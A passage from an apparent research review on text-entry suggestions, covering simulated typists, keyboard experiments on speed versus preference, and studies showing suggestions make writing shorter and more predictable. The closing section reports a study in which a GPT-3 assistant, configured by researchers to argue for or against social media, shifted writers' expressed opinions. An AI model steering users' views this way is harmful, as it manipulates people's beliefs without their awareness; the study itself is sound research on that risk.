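Allowing two-word suggestions didn't help either. The reward fell even for an "oracle", a policy that knows the target sentence and never shows a wrong suggestion. In one case the user had typed "i am gr" on the way to "i am great, how are you?". The language model could pass the oracle only five candidates, which completed the text as "grateful", "grateful for", "grateful to", "great for" and "great with". "Great" came sixth, so the oracle had no correct suggestion to show. A real typist might have accepted "great for" and deleted "for", but the idealised user accepts only exact matches.

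### Timing nine people

The researchers then checked their time penalties against real behaviour. They asked nine people who used computers at work to type 42 sentences on a keyboard with and without inline suggestions. In the recordings, they found 3,968 cases in which someone had pressed the same key after the same text under both conditions. They treated the extra time taken with a suggestion on screen as that suggestion's cognitive load.

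The average delay was 21 milliseconds and did not grow significantly with the length of the suggestion, so the team set α to 0. Correct suggestions delayed the next key by about 9 milliseconds, and incorrect ones by about 50. The team found no sign that people grew fatigued and accepted fewer suggestions after seeing many of them, but a session of 42 sentences is short compared with months of daily use.

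When they ran the simulation again with these costs, the best threshold was 0, which means always-on suggestions. A one-step calculation for a completion of three letters shows why. If the guess is right, it saves 3 × 521 = 1,563 milliseconds of writing and costs 10, using the team's rounded figure. If it is wrong, it costs 50. Showing it pays on average if

p × 1,553 > (1 − p) × 50

or whenever p exceeds 50/1,603, which is about 3%. Since the system always picks the likeliest word it can find, its guess will usually be better than that. A wrong suggestion costs the user less than a tenth of the time she takes to write one character, so the system can afford to be wrong about 30 times for every time it is right.

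### From always-on suggestions to what users want

Chitnis and colleagues reason that since users don't prefer always-on suggestions, something other than speed must matter to them. This argument holds only if always-on suggestions are the fastest for people at a keyboard and people don't want them.

The first premise depends on an awkward mixture of data, because it divides delays measured on a keyboard by the writing time from the handwriting data. At 521 milliseconds per character, a person writes about 23 words per minute. A competent typist might take 200 milliseconds, or 60 words per minute, and a suggestion then saves her much less time. The following table repeats the calculation for a three-letter completion at both speeds. Its last column assumes, as before, that the system could offer the same word one letter later without risk.

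| Time per character | Time to press the accept key | Lowest probability that pays in one step | Lowest probability if the system could wait a letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 521 ms | Not counted | 3.1% | 8.8% |
| 200 ms | Not counted | 7.8% | 20% |
| 200 ms | 200 ms | 11.4% | 20% |

At keyboard speed, the case for showing every suggestion is much weaker. Suggestions would still save time at fairly low probabilities, so showing them often might remain the fastest choice. But the numbers no longer justify a threshold of 0, and using Tab to accept a one-letter completion would save no time.

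The measured delays may also be too small. The comparison includes only cases in which people pressed the same key with and without a suggestion. People accept a suggestion by pressing Tab, which they wouldn't press without one, so accepted suggestions seem to have been left out. If so, the 9 milliseconds is the average delay for correct suggestions that people ignored or declined. A single quick eye movement (saccade) takes 20 to 30 milliseconds, so such a short average delay may mean that people often didn't look. Reading a suggestion, recognising it as right and deciding to accept it could take much longer. The measure also stops at the next key, so it misses any hesitation later in the word.

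The participants copied sentences that the software gave them, so they knew exactly which word came next and could reject a wrong suggestion at a glance. Someone composing a message may not have settled on a word, and a suggestion can make her reconsider. The researchers acknowledge that free writing might give different results.

An experiment with people also casts doubt on the first premise. Roy and colleagues found that very accurate suggestions made people faster on tablets and phones but not on desktop computers. If handling a suggestion on a keyboard took only 9 to 50 milliseconds, very accurate suggestions should have made desktop users noticeably faster too.

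The study doesn't support the second premise, because the researchers didn't ask the nine participants what they preferred. They cite Quinn and Zhai, but the participants in that study preferred more assertive suggestions even though typing with them was slower, as Chitnis and his co-authors correctly report elsewhere in the paper. That result shows that people don't always prefer the fastest option, but it gives no reason to think that they want fewer suggestions than the fastest policy would show.

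The team's practical advice is therefore better supported than their argument for it. They recommend that researchers stop trying to increase the typing speed of idealised users and focus on realistic ones, who make mistakes and don't accept every correct word. The simulations support this advice directly, because a simple threshold already saved an idealised user nearly as much time as possible.

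### When the typist looks

The idealised user spends the same short time on every suggestion. On a phone, people can also choose when to look at suggestions, and *Design and Analysis of Intelligent Text Entry Systems with Function Structure Models* (Kristensson and Müllners, 2021) calculates how much that choice matters. Its simulated typist considers suggestions only for words of at least a certain length, types a certain number of letters before first looking, and stops checking after a certain number of letters if the right word hasn't appeared.

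As in the earlier phone example, each key press takes 0.26 seconds and each look at the suggestions takes 0.45, whether or not the look succeeds. Without suggestions, the typist writes about 46 words per minute. Kristensson's article counts selecting a suggestion as part of the look, but in the simulation it takes another key press, which replaces the space she would otherwise type.

The researchers tested the simulated typist on real emails written on mobile devices. Suggestions changed its speed by between −8.8 and +2.9 words per minute, depending only on its rules for when to look at them. It did best when it ignored suggestions for words of fewer than six letters and typed the first three letters of longer words before looking. Looking before typing any letters always slowed it down, and it gained time only if it typed at least two letters first.

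The strategies that saved the most keystrokes were among the slow ones. Some saved over 40% of keystrokes but made typing slower than ignoring suggestions would have. The fastest strategy saved only 9.4%. A team that tuned its keyboard to maximise keystroke savings could therefore encourage people to look at suggestions too often and too early.

The 0.45 seconds account for most of the contrast with the always-on result. When three letters of a word remain, a correct suggestion saves 3 × 0.26 = 0.78 seconds of typing. A 0.45-second look therefore saves time on average only if the suggestion has more than a 0.45/0.78, or 58%, chance of being correct. In the nine-person study, the figure was 3%. Part of this gap is real, because the phone shows suggestions in a separate bar, not inline. But Kristensson and Müllners also count the time taken by a deliberate look, while the nine-person study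 averages the delay over all suggestions on screen, including those nobody noticed. If a deliberate look took 450 milliseconds there too, an average delay of 50 milliseconds would mean that people looked at about one wrong suggestion in nine.

The best policy therefore depends on whether the typist can ignore suggestions. If she can, showing them all the time wastes little of her time, because she looks only when doing so is likely to save time. If she can't help looking at every new word in the bar, the keyboard should show suggestions more selectively. Kristensson and Müllners propose withholding them until she has typed two letters, and favouring words of six letters or more.

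The researchers also varied the quality of the suggestions by replacing some of the language model's guesses with the correct word. As accuracy rose, the best strategy was to look sooner and to consider shorter words. When looking became slower relative to typing, it was best to look at suggestions more sparingly. These results describe the fastest strategy under given conditions, and the researchers state that they don't try to predict how actual users behave.

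### A simulated typist who likes suggestions

*Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing to Guide Intelligent Text Entry* (Li and Feit, 2026) does try to reproduce real behaviour. In its model, WSTypist, the simulated typist learns when to look and when to pick a word. At each step it looks at the keyboard, the text or the suggestion list, and it can type a letter, delete one, pick a suggestion or pause. It makes spelling mistakes, and unless it looks at the text it becomes less sure of how much of the word it has typed. Seeing the right word in the list also shows it how to spell that word.

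Once she has finished a word, she receives a reward with three parts:

reward = (1 − E^b) − g × T/L + P × picked

E is the share of errors left in the word, T is the time she took and L is the word's length. The constants b and g set how much errors and time matter. "Picked" is 1 if she used a suggestion and 0 if she didn't, and P is a bonus for using one, regardless of speed or accuracy. Li and Feit added this bonus, which they call reliance, because earlier studies had found that people use suggestions even when these don't make them faster. It stands for a mixture of habit, reduced effort and the satisfaction of seeing the keyboard offer the right word.

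The simulations assume very different costs:

| | Chitnis and colleagues, original | Chitnis and colleagues, measured | Kristensson and Müllners | Li and Feit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering a character | 521 ms | 521 ms | 260 ms | 150–350 ms |
| Looking at a suggestion | 60 ms + 40 ms per letter | 10 ms if right, 50 ms if wrong | 450 ms | About 200 ms per eye movement |
| Selecting it | Nothing | Nothing | 260 ms, but saves typing a space | About 760 ms |
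| What counts besides time | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Accuracy and a bonus for picking |

To fit the model, Li and Feit adjusted the typist's memory, finger speed, spelling knowledge and reliance until her behaviour resembled that of 27 people from their own earlier eye-tracking study. They then removed one component at a time. Without the bonus, the results changed as follows:

| | People | Full model | Model without the bonus |
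|---|---|---|---|
| Words with a suggestion picked | 18% | 20% | 8% |
| Words with a look but no pick | 38% | 36% | 2% |
| Share of viewing time on the list | 20% | 19% | 9% |
| Keystroke savings | 14% | 15% | 6% |
| Words per minute | 42.7 | 45.3 | 44.2 |

The full model comes close to the human averages, partly because the researchers tuned it to these same measures. People's typing speeds also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 13 words per minute, so coming within one standard deviation is not a demanding test.

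The last column is more informative. A simulated typist who cares only about speed and accuracy picks suggestions less than half as often as people do, and almost never looks at the list without picking a suggestion. The researchers had to make the bonus large to match people's behavior. They searched between 0.5 and 0.7, on a scale where the whole difference between a word with no errors and one that is entirely wrong counts as 1. One possible explanation is that people value suggestions for reasons other than time.

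Li and Feit offer another explanation, however. Using suggestions well is hard to discover, and the simulated typist may never learn it without a direct reward for picking them. The speeds are consistent with this, since the typist with the bonus was slightly faster than the one without it and so wasn't giving up time to use suggestions. Within the model, the bonus may have worked partly as a training aid.

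Some of the apparently wasted looks at the suggestion list are also useful. When the researchers gave the simulated typist perfect spelling, the share of words with a look but no pick fell from 36% to 19%, and typing speed rose to 51 words per minute. This suggests the typist had been using the list to look up spellings.

### When better suggestions slow the typist down

Because the simulated typist learns, Li and Feit could change the keyboard and observe how the typist adapted. In one test they varied accuracy, the chance that the right word appears before the typist has finished typing it. As accuracy rose from 20% to 80%, the typist picked more suggestions but also checked them more often without finding the right word. At 80%, these failed checks rose sharply and typing speed fell. At 100%, failed checks became rare and typing was clearly faster than at the lower accuracy levels.

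The researchers think that at 80% accuracy the simulated user relied on the list too much, although she couldn't predict when it would fail. They recommend an accuracy of 60–70% unless a keyboard can get well beyond 80%. The exact range probably depends on the details of the model, and nobody has yet confirmed it with people. But the simulation shows that a team can improve its suggestions by the usual measure and still slow people down, because people respond by checking them more often.

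This recommendation is based on typing speed and failed looks. The simulated typist's reward includes the bonus for picking a suggestion, which it earned more often at 80%. Measured by that reward, the typist may have been better off at 80% despite typing more slowly.

The same conflict appears in a test where the researchers varied how readily the keyboard suggested the capitalised form of words like "Friday".

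| Priority of capitalised words | Capitalised suggestions picked | Capitals the typist skipped | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15% | 65% | 38.6 |
| Normal | 20% | 74% | 35.0 |
| High | 31% | 82% | 31.7 |

Giving these words priority doubled the number of picks compared with the low setting and reduced speed by 18%. Li and Feit note the loss of speed but suggest that the change could benefit people who often type names or like to let the keyboard handle capitals. In the other test, they treat slower typing with more picks as a warning. Both readings are reasonable, but choosing between them depends on how much time real people would give up for the convenience, which the simulation can't measure.

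In two other tests, the changes that increased the typist's use of suggestions also increased her speed. She reached 49 words per minute when the keyboard prioritised longer words, compared with 41 when it favoured shorter ones. This agrees with the advice of Kristensson and Müllners. Moving the top suggestion from the bar into the text raised her speed from 43 to 52, and a shortcut key for accepting it raised it to 54. Her eye shifts also fell from 1.2 per word to about 0.8. If real typists respond in the same way, designers can make such changes without knowing how their users trade time against convenience.

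### What designers can learn from a simulated user

A simulated user's preferences are whatever the programmer writes into the reward. The idealised user can't get annoyed by a wrong word, so simulation could not have revealed whether real people do. It can still show how much wrong words would have to annoy people for the best policy to change.

Suppose a typist takes 200 milliseconds per character, and a wrong suggestion annoys her as much as losing a further c milliseconds would. Leaving out the accept key, a three-letter completion is worth showing in one step if its probability exceeds

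(50 + c) / (640 + c)

The right threshold is 7.8% with no annoyance, and rises to 20% if c is 100, the value for the fast typist in the earlier invented example. A threshold of 30% is right for someone who would give up about 0.2 seconds to avoid each wrong suggestion. A designer who sets it at 30% is therefore guessing that users would make that trade, which could be tested, for instance, by letting people choose between a slower keyboard with fewer suggestions and a faster one with more.

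WSTypist works in the other direction, inferring from what people do how much they must like picking suggestions. This is a form of revealed preference and has the usual weakness that anything the rest of the model gets wrong ends up in the bonus, whether that is a poor estimate of how long a look takes or a habit the typist would be glad to lose. A stricter test would be to estimate the bonus from people's behaviour on one keyboard and use it, unchanged, to predict what the same people do on another. Li and Feit say that researchers will still need human studies to find out whether good results on objective measures make users more satisfied.

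Kristensson and Müllners suggest combining the two kinds of evidence. A simulation can identify when suggestions would clearly save a user time. If she ignores them anyway, researchers can ask her why. She might, for example, find it stressful to look at them.

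## Laboratory experiments on typing speed and preference

To compare what people prefer with what makes them faster, researchers have timed volunteers copying sentences with different kinds of suggestions and asked for their opinions, which simulations can't provide. Suggestions usually slowed people down. In the experiment that most directly compared suggestion policies, people preferred the ones that made them slower.

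### Always, sometimes or never

In *A Cost–Benefit Study of Text Entry Suggestion Interaction*, Quinn and Zhai varied a keyboard's "assertiveness", or how readily it presents suggestions. An "extraverted" keyboard always showed suggestions, an "introverted" one never did, and an "ambiverted" one showed them only when their probability passed a threshold. With more assertive keyboards, people pressed fewer keys and liked the keyboard better, but typed more slowly on average.

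These participants resemble the second typist in the earlier invented example, who wanted suggestions at every step even though they slowed her down. Both results are averages, so they don't show whether the people who lost time also liked the suggestions. If fast typists accounted for most of the lost time and slow typists liked the suggestions most, a keyboard that adapted to typing speed might satisfy both groups.

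According to Roy and colleagues, the software prevented all typing errors. This may have made suggestions look slower than they are in ordinary use, where picking the right word from the list can save someone several presses of the backspace key.

Later researchers have drawn different lessons from the experiment. Chitnis and colleagues cite it to support the view that users don't want always-on suggestions. Roy and colleagues take it to show nearly the opposite, that people prefer suggestions to update after every keystroke even though this slows them down. Li and Feit cite it as evidence that people often prefer designs that feel less demanding, even if these save little time.

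Quinn and Zhai's own summary supports Roy and colleagues' reading. Li and Feit's reading is compatible with it if pressing fewer keys makes typing feel easier. Chitnis and colleagues could still be right about their keyboard, because its suggestions appeared inline, where they are harder to ignore than in a phone's suggestion bar.

### Better suggestions on three devices

Quinn and Zhai changed how often suggestions appeared. Roy and colleagues instead changed the suggestions' accuracy, defined as the share of characters a person could avoid typing by picking every correct suggestion as soon as it appeared. They set accuracy at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, with 12 people at each level. The 36 participants joined by video call and copied 20 phrases on each of their own devices: a desktop or laptop computer, a tablet and a phone.

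At 0.9 the right word appeared almost at once, and some participants called the suggestions "unnaturally accurate". At 0.1 the software was designed to hold back the right word, and some participants noticed. The researchers measured 0.55 for Apple's desktop software with one suggestion and 0.69 with three, so the middle level was a little worse than a commercial product of the time and the top level was much better.

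Before the main task, everyone copied ten phrases without suggestions, which gave each person a natural speed for comparison.

| Device | Natural speed (words per minute) | Speed with suggestions | Difference | Keystroke savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop | 76.5 | 68.2 | −8.3 | 5% |
| Tablet | 35.0 | 32.6 | −2.4 | 22% |
| Phone | 29.9 | 30.8 | +0.9 | 26% |

These figures combine all three levels of accuracy. Averaged across devices, typing speed was 38.2 words per minute at an accuracy of 0.1 and 50.4 at 0.9, which implies about 43 at 0.5. People's average natural speed was about 47, so the suggestions slowed them by about nine words per minute at the lowest accuracy and about four at the middle one, and sped them up by about three at the highest. One very fast typist, who slowed by 79 words per minute at the lowest accuracy, accounts for about two of the nine.

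Only slow typists with very accurate suggestions tended to gain speed, and even the best suggestions didn't help on desktops. The phone condition probably made suggestions look more useful than they normally are, because participants had to hold the phone in the air and type with the thumb of the same hand. Practice is unlikely to explain the losses in speed, since people typed without suggestions first and would have had more practice by the time they used them. Some may have been tired by then, though.

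Saving keystrokes increased typing speed surprisingly little. At the 0.9 level, phone users skipped 62% of the characters. If each skipped character had saved a proportional amount of typing time, they would have reached nearly 80 words per minute. They can't have come close, since phone users averaged 30.8 words per minute over the three levels. Looking at the suggestion bar, judging the words and moving the thumb must have taken up most of the time they could have saved.

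Earlier experiments that Roy and colleagues review show the same pattern. Venkatagiri found that a list of 15 words saved more keystrokes than a list of five but left entry speed unchanged. In 1996, Koester and Levine found that suggestions slowed down people with spinal cord injuries who typed with a stick held in the mouth, even though each keystroke they avoided must have spared them effort. Prediction has improved since then, and in a later experiment by Trnka and colleagues, a better algorithm made people faster.

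Participants also rated whether the keyboard and suggestions were satisfactory and whether the suggestions were distracting. They were more satisfied and less distracted at an accuracy of 0.9 than at 0.1 or 0.5. Roy and colleagues conclude that satisfaction rises with accuracy even in the range where speed doesn't, but their tests found no significant difference in satisfaction between 0.1 and 0.5. The comparison between devices is better evidence that speed and satisfaction don't always rise together. Very accurate suggestions made people faster only on tablets and phones, yet the researchers found no sign that accuracy raised satisfaction less on desktops. With so few people at each accuracy level, they could easily have missed such a difference.

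Nobody rated a keyboard without suggestions, and each person saw only one level of accuracy. Unlike Quinn and Zhai's results, the ratings therefore can't show whether participants would have chosen the suggestions they saw over no suggestions.

Because suggestions did little to increase typing speed, Roy and colleagues advise companies and researchers to work on faster ways of entering text instead. That makes sense if speed is the goal, but a company that cared more about satisfaction could take the same results as a reason to improve its suggestions.

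The desktop results may not apply to inline suggestions. Suggestions appeared in a bar at the bottom of the screen, and people picked a word by pressing 1, 2 or 3, so handling a suggestion probably took longer than in the nine-person study by Chitnis and colleagues. Roy and colleagues say it is unclear whether people use inline suggestions the same way. Inline suggestions might be quicker to handle but more distracting, and a designer who chose the layout by speed alone would then overlook the distraction.

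### What it costs to pick a word

A larger study seems to measure how much time each suggestion takes. For *The Effects of Predictive Features of Mobile Keyboards on Text Entry Speed*, Alharbi, Stuerzlinger and Putze (2020) recruited 170 Android users through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and analysed data from 150 of them. Each person copied 30 phrases on their usual keyboard, and the researchers' software showed its own panel of suggestions above it.

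People picked about two words for every three phrases. This saved them an average of 3.43 characters per phrase, or roughly 11% of the typing. Words they picked took 7.07 seconds to enter, compared with 4.98 seconds for the average word. The researchers conclude that picking a word takes about two seconds longer than typing it.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of picking, because people decided which words to pick. They chose words of seven letters on average, while the words in the phrase collection average about four. At the participants' average speed of 33 words per minute, typing three more letters takes about 1.1 seconds, which is half the difference. People may also have turned to the panel when they were already stuck. Phrases that included a pick were slower too, but Roy and colleagues found that slow typists use more suggestions than fast ones, so their phrases would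 have been slow anyway.

The reported times are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the data. At 4.98 seconds per word, a six-word phrase would take 30 seconds and 30 phrases would take 15 minutes, but the average participant finished the whole experiment in nine minutes. Other figures in the paper suggest that picking a suggested word could even save time. People picked a word 0.97 seconds after their last keystroke, and each pick supplied 5.2 characters, which an average participant would have needed about 1.9 seconds to type. Each pick would therefore save about 0.9 seconds, before subtracting the time people spent looking at suggestions without picking one.

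The two-second figure is therefore a poor estimate of how much time people lose to a suggestion. Roy and colleagues had a much smaller sample, but their comparison with each person's natural speed is stronger evidence that suggestions slow people down.

### Less effort and help with spelling

The simplest explanation for why people like suggestions that slow them down is that they would rather look at suggestions than tap keys. Quinn and Zhai's participants pressed fewer keys with the keyboards they preferred, and Li and Feit note that people often find suggestions easier despite the extra looking and judging.

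Direct evidence of reduced effort is thin, however. Roy and colleagues also gave their participants the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire. From the lowest to the highest accuracy level, the share of characters people skipped rose from 2% to 44%, but their ratings of effort and mental demand didn't change significantly. The result for physical demand was borderline. Either the reduction in workload was small, or 12 people per level were too few to detect it.

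Suggestions can also help with spelling, capital letters and apostrophes. This help probably mattered little to Quinn and Zhai's participants, because they were copying sentences and could see how to spell the words. In everyday writing it is another reason to want suggestions, so laboratory ratings may understate how much people who struggle with spelling value them.

### Losing ground and gaining it

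People also judge software by whether it seems to help them progress or set them back. Loss aversion is the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys a gain of the same size. *Loss Aversion and Preferences in Interaction* (Quinn and Cockburn, 2020) tested whether loss aversion affects how people feel about software that sometimes helps and sometimes hinders them.

The researchers studied text selection, not autocomplete. In the assisted version, the selection snapped to word boundaries as people highlighted a passage. Snapping helps when people want whole words but gets in the way when they want to stop partway through one. Participants chose whether they preferred selecting text with or without snapping.

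The two experiments differed in how people overrode an unhelpful snap. In the first, they had to move the selection backwards, giving up characters they had already selected correctly. In the second, they pressed a key and waited for an animation to finish. Speed and errors were comparable, so people who cared only about performance should have felt much the same about both. As the researchers' model predicted, people were averse to the snapping when it made them give up characters but not when they only had to wait.

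As a simplified example, suppose that snapping moves someone one character forward in six selections out of ten and one character back in the other four, for a net gain of two characters. If she minds each loss twice as much as she enjoys a gain, the four losses count as eight, and snapping is worth −2 to her. *Economic behaviour and psychological biases in human–computer interaction* (Quinn, 2016) reports that in the first experiment snapping had to save people a substantial amount of time to overcome their dislike of it.

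Loss aversion alone would make people like suggestions less than their speed warrants, but Quinn and Zhai found the reverse. This may be because a wrong word in a suggestion bar delays the typist briefly but leaves every letter she has typed in place, much like waiting for the animation, while a correct word moves her several letters ahead at once. Quinn also describes a third experiment, on dragging and dropping, in which people preferred assistance that gave them small amounts of progress even though it slowed them down substantially. Their choice looks very much like the preference for the assertive keyboard.

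Autocorrection can replace letters that were right. In the study by Alharbi and colleagues, 7% of automatic corrections were wrong, and editing a wrong one took 5.5 seconds on average. About half of the wrong corrections were further from the intended word than what the person had typed. Autocorrection had no significant effect on average typing speed, but Alharbi and Stuerzlinger (2022) found that it directly affected people's frustration and how demanding they found the task.

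If the results from text selection carry over to typing, one wrong autocorrection could bother people more than several wrong words in a suggestion bar that waste the same total time. A designer who penalized every lost second equally would then show too few suggestions and make too many automatic corrections.

### Misjudged odds and misjudged time

People may also use suggestions in ways that don't serve their own aims. In *Probability Weighting in Interactive Decisions*, Cockburn, Gutwin and colleagues (2022) start from the finding that people overreact to unlikely events and underreact to likely ones. They reason that people will therefore use inaccurate assistance too much and accurate assistance too little.

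The phone timings from the earlier sections illustrate how this would work. Looking at the suggestions takes 0.45 seconds, and typing each letter takes 0.26. With seven letters left, looking saves time on average if the right word has more than a 25% chance of being there. If the true chance is 20% but feels like 26%, the typist looks when she shouldn't. With three letters left, the chance has to exceed 58%. If it is really 65% but feels like 50%, she keeps typing when looking would save time on average.

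Suwanaposee (2024), in *Cognitive Biases and Perceptual Distortions in Human-Computer Interaction*, tested the prediction with five suggestion systems, each with a different chance of showing the word a person needed. As predicted, people examined the suggestions too much when accuracy was low and too little when it was high. Roy and colleagues' results are consistent with the finding for high accuracy, since people at the highest accuracy realised only about half of the possible savings. But some of them typed fast enough to have good reason to ignore even an excellent suggestion.

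This bias is a problem for designers who rely on revealed preference. If people look at poor suggestions too often and good ones too rarely, their behaviour makes the poor ones seem more useful than they are and the good ones less useful.

Typists may also fail to notice that suggestions slow them down. In another of her experiments, Suwanaposee found that beeps of increasing tempo made an interaction seem shorter, so a person's sense of elapsed time can differ from the actual time. People who see whole words appear with one tap might feel that they are typing quickly even when they aren't.

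If Quinn and Zhai's participants knew that always-on suggestions were slower and wanted them anyway, they were trading time for something they valued more. If they thought these suggestions were faster, their preference might have changed once they saw their times. An experimenter could find out by showing people their speed under each policy before asking which they would keep. Alharbi and colleagues showed people their average speed after each phrase, but the average combined phrases with and without picks, so participants couldn't use it to judge whether picking words was worthwhile.

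### Copying a phrase and writing a message

Researchers ask people to copy phrases so that they can count errors and give everyone the same amount to write. But copying removes much of what suggestions might do, good or bad, because the typist already knows the next word. Roy and colleagues told participants to type as fast and precisely as possible, which made speed the goal regardless of what each person would normally have wanted.

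Buschek, Zürn and Eiband (2021) had 156 people compose emails while seeing zero, one, three or six suggested phrases at a time. Multiple suggestions helped people with ideas but made them less efficient. Non-native speakers of English benefited more than native speakers from seeing more suggestions. A copying task can't measure help with ideas, and the value of that help differed between writers. The best number of suggestions for speed was therefore not necessarily the best number for someone writing in a second language.

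The sessions were also short, lasting about an hour in the study by Roy and colleagues and nine minutes in the one by Alharbi and colleagues. Participants in both studies had never used the suggestion software before. In the simulation by Kristensson and Müllners, the same suggestions could slow a typist down or speed her up depending on when she looked at them. People might learn better habits over several weeks, in which case these experiments exaggerate the lasting loss of speed. They might equally grow tired of interruptions that seemed harmless in the first hour.

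Ratings taken straight after a task have another weakness. A fourth experiment by Quinn found some support for the peak–end rule, which says that people judge an experience by its most intense moment and its ending, and for duration neglect, the tendency to give little weight to how long it lasted. If people judge keyboards in the same way, a few well-timed suggestions near the end of a session could raise the rating a good deal, while the extra minutes that suggestions added would hardly lower it.

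## Experiments on how suggestions change what people write

Time saved is harder to interpret when suggestions change what people write, because the times with and without suggestions are then for different texts. This doesn't happen when people copy a set phrase in a laboratory, or with the idealised user in the simulations. In ordinary writing, though, a person may take a word she hadn't planned to use because it is already on the screen.

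Suppose she is describing a photograph of a baseball game and means to write "hitter", but her phone offers "man". With the phone timings from the earlier sections, typing "hitter" and a space takes 7 × 0.26 = 1.82 seconds. Looking at the suggestion and tapping it takes 0.45 + 0.26 = 0.71 seconds, so she finishes the word 1.1 seconds sooner. She would have saved the same amount of time if the phone had offered "hitter". Whether "man" leaves her better off depends on whether she would take 1.1 seconds longer to write the more exact word. Nobody can tell this from the log, because it doesn't include the word she dropped.

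This loss falls under the quality of the result in the theory section's sum of benefits. The change could also be a gain, since the software may suggest a better word than the one she had in mind. Researchers have shown fairly clearly that suggestions change texts, but they have less often asked whether the writers minded.

### Phrases as ideas, words as predictions

In *On Suggesting Phrases vs. Predicting Words for Mobile Text Composition*, Arnold, Gajos and Kalai (2016) asked 20 students to write four restaurant reviews each on a small touchscreen. The keyboard always offered three possible next words. For two of the reviews, it also showed, in small type under each suggested word, the five words likely to follow it. Tapping the same button repeatedly inserted the same words in both versions, so the only difference was whether the writer could see the phrase in advance.

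When people saw phrases, 45% of the words in their reviews came from suggestions, compared with 28% when they saw single words. This was partly because they typed out fewer words that the keyboard was already offering. But they also chose different words. The keyboard had been offering 63% of the words in their reviews when they entered them, whether they tapped or typed them, compared with 51% when it suggested single words. Participants were also more likely to say that the phrases gave them ideas. The researchers conclude that people take phrases as suggestions about what to say and single words as predictions of what they are about to type.

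Typing speed was nearly the same, at 20.0 words per minute with phrases and 20.9 without. People inserted successive words faster when the keyboard showed those words in advance, but they took longer to accept the first one. The two keyboards led to different reviews, but a designer who compared them only by speed would have no reason to choose one over the other.

Eleven writers preferred single-word suggestions and nine preferred phrases. Some liked the help with ideas and style, while others found the phrases trite and wanted to use their own words. Independent raters found no significant difference in quality. The figures on behaviour exclude 19 of the 80 reviews, in which suggestions supplied more than 95% of the text, so they don't cover the heaviest use.

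### Shorter captions

All of those reviews were written with some kind of suggestion, so the experiment couldn't show whether single-word suggestions also influence content. In *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* (2020), Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos tested this by having 109 people caption 12 photographs on their own touchscreen devices. Each person wrote four captions with three suggested words always visible, four with no suggestions, and four with suggestions that appeared only above a confidence threshold, which was set so that they would appear about half the time. The researchers asked for specific and accurate captions and promised a bonus for the best ones.

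The researchers counted a word as predictable if it was among the software's top three predictions before the writer had typed its first letter. This measure depends only on the finished text, so they could also apply it to captions written without suggestions.

| | No suggestions | Only when confident | Always |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per caption | 14.6 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Unpredictable words per caption | 6.7 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
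| Captions with an uncorrected typing error | 17% | 6% | 6% |
| Votes for "most helpful" keyboard | 20 | 101 | 206 |

Captions written with suggestions contained about one fewer unpredictable word. Sometimes people may have substituted a more predictable word, as in this study's example of "man" for "hitter". They may also have skipped words. Someone about to type "green tennis court" might see "tennis" suggested, tap it and leave out "green". In 69% of the captions written without suggestions, the researchers found at least one place where a suggestion could have led the writer to skip a word. In an exploratory count, they found about 0.3 fewer adjectives per caption when suggestions were always visible.

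A wish to save effort doesn't fully explain the difference. People wrote their longest captions without suggestions, when they had to tap out every letter. If they had only wanted to tap fewer keys, those captions would have been the shortest.

Suggestions made typing faster overall, but fast typists gained less, and some of the fastest slowed down. Measuring time per caption instead of typing speed would show a larger saving, because the captions were also shorter. People typed equally fast with the confident-only and always-on keyboards, but the confident-only one would look better by that measure because people wrote slightly less with it.

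At the end, participants reviewed their captions and named the keyboard that had helped most with each of accuracy, specificity and speed. The keyboard without suggestions got only 20 of the 327 votes, so at most 20 of the 109 participants thought it had helped them most to be specific. The always-on keyboard got twice as many votes as the confident-only one, although it was no faster. Participants reported less mental and physical effort with suggestions, by about one point on a seven-point scale, which is clearer evidence that suggestions reduce effort than the copying experiments gave.

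Some features of the experiment probably made suggestions more popular. The keyboard had no autocorrection and people could edit only by backspacing, so typing without help was harder than usual. The software also encouraged 48 people who had ignored the suggestions during practice to try again. Participants could see all their captions, but they had described each photograph only once, so they couldn't compare two captions of the same photograph to see what they had left out.

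### Several phrases at once

The email experiment by Buschek and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much longer people take to write when they get help with ideas from several suggested phrases. Each participant wrote four short emails with suggestions of up to four words from GPT-2, a language model that the researchers had trained further on business emails.

| Phrases shown at once | Time per email | Time to find and accept a phrase | Suggested words in the email | People who called this number "just right" |
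|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 196 s | – | – | – |
| 1 | 188 s | 2.4 s | 14.7 | 34% |
| 3 | 209 s | 4.0 s | 21.5 | 62% |
| 6 | 247 s | 5.5 s | 19.7 | 44% |

Emails written with six suggested phrases took significantly longer than those with one or none, but the other differences in time could be due to chance. Judging by average time alone, a designer who wanted to save time would show one phrase, but more people were satisfied with three. People also changed accepted phrases less often when they had more to choose from (18% of the time with six phrases and 26% with one), which suggests they were finding wording closer to what they wanted. In open comments, 22% praised the inspiration from the suggestions, and 15% mentioned efficiency.

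Non-native speakers of English used about 21 suggested words per email, compared with 14 for native speakers. When a single phrase was suggested, non-native speakers' average time fell from 234 to 215 seconds and native speakers' rose from 140 to 148, but both changes could have been due to chance. Non-native speakers were also more likely to say that the suggestions had led them to use words they wouldn't have used otherwise. They felt less like the author than native speakers did, though the typical participant in each group still agreed that they were the author.

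The suggestions led people to use more stock phrases. Wording from "let me know if you have any questions" was three to ten times as common in emails written with suggestions. Birthday emails written without suggestions were much more likely to contain phrases such as "have a lovely day". Someone writing to an office in a second language may welcome a standard phrase but might regret using one in a birthday greeting.

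### Suggestions with an opinion

Larger models can continue a writer's argument, not only her sentence. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant based on the language model GPT-3, which the researchers had set up to argue either for or against social media. When the writer paused, the assistant showed a continuation in grey that she could accept word by word.

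The researchers had other people judge the opinion in each sentence. Writers with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. On a scale from −1 to 1, the opinions in the posts shifted by 0.29 on average, or half a standard deviation. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone.

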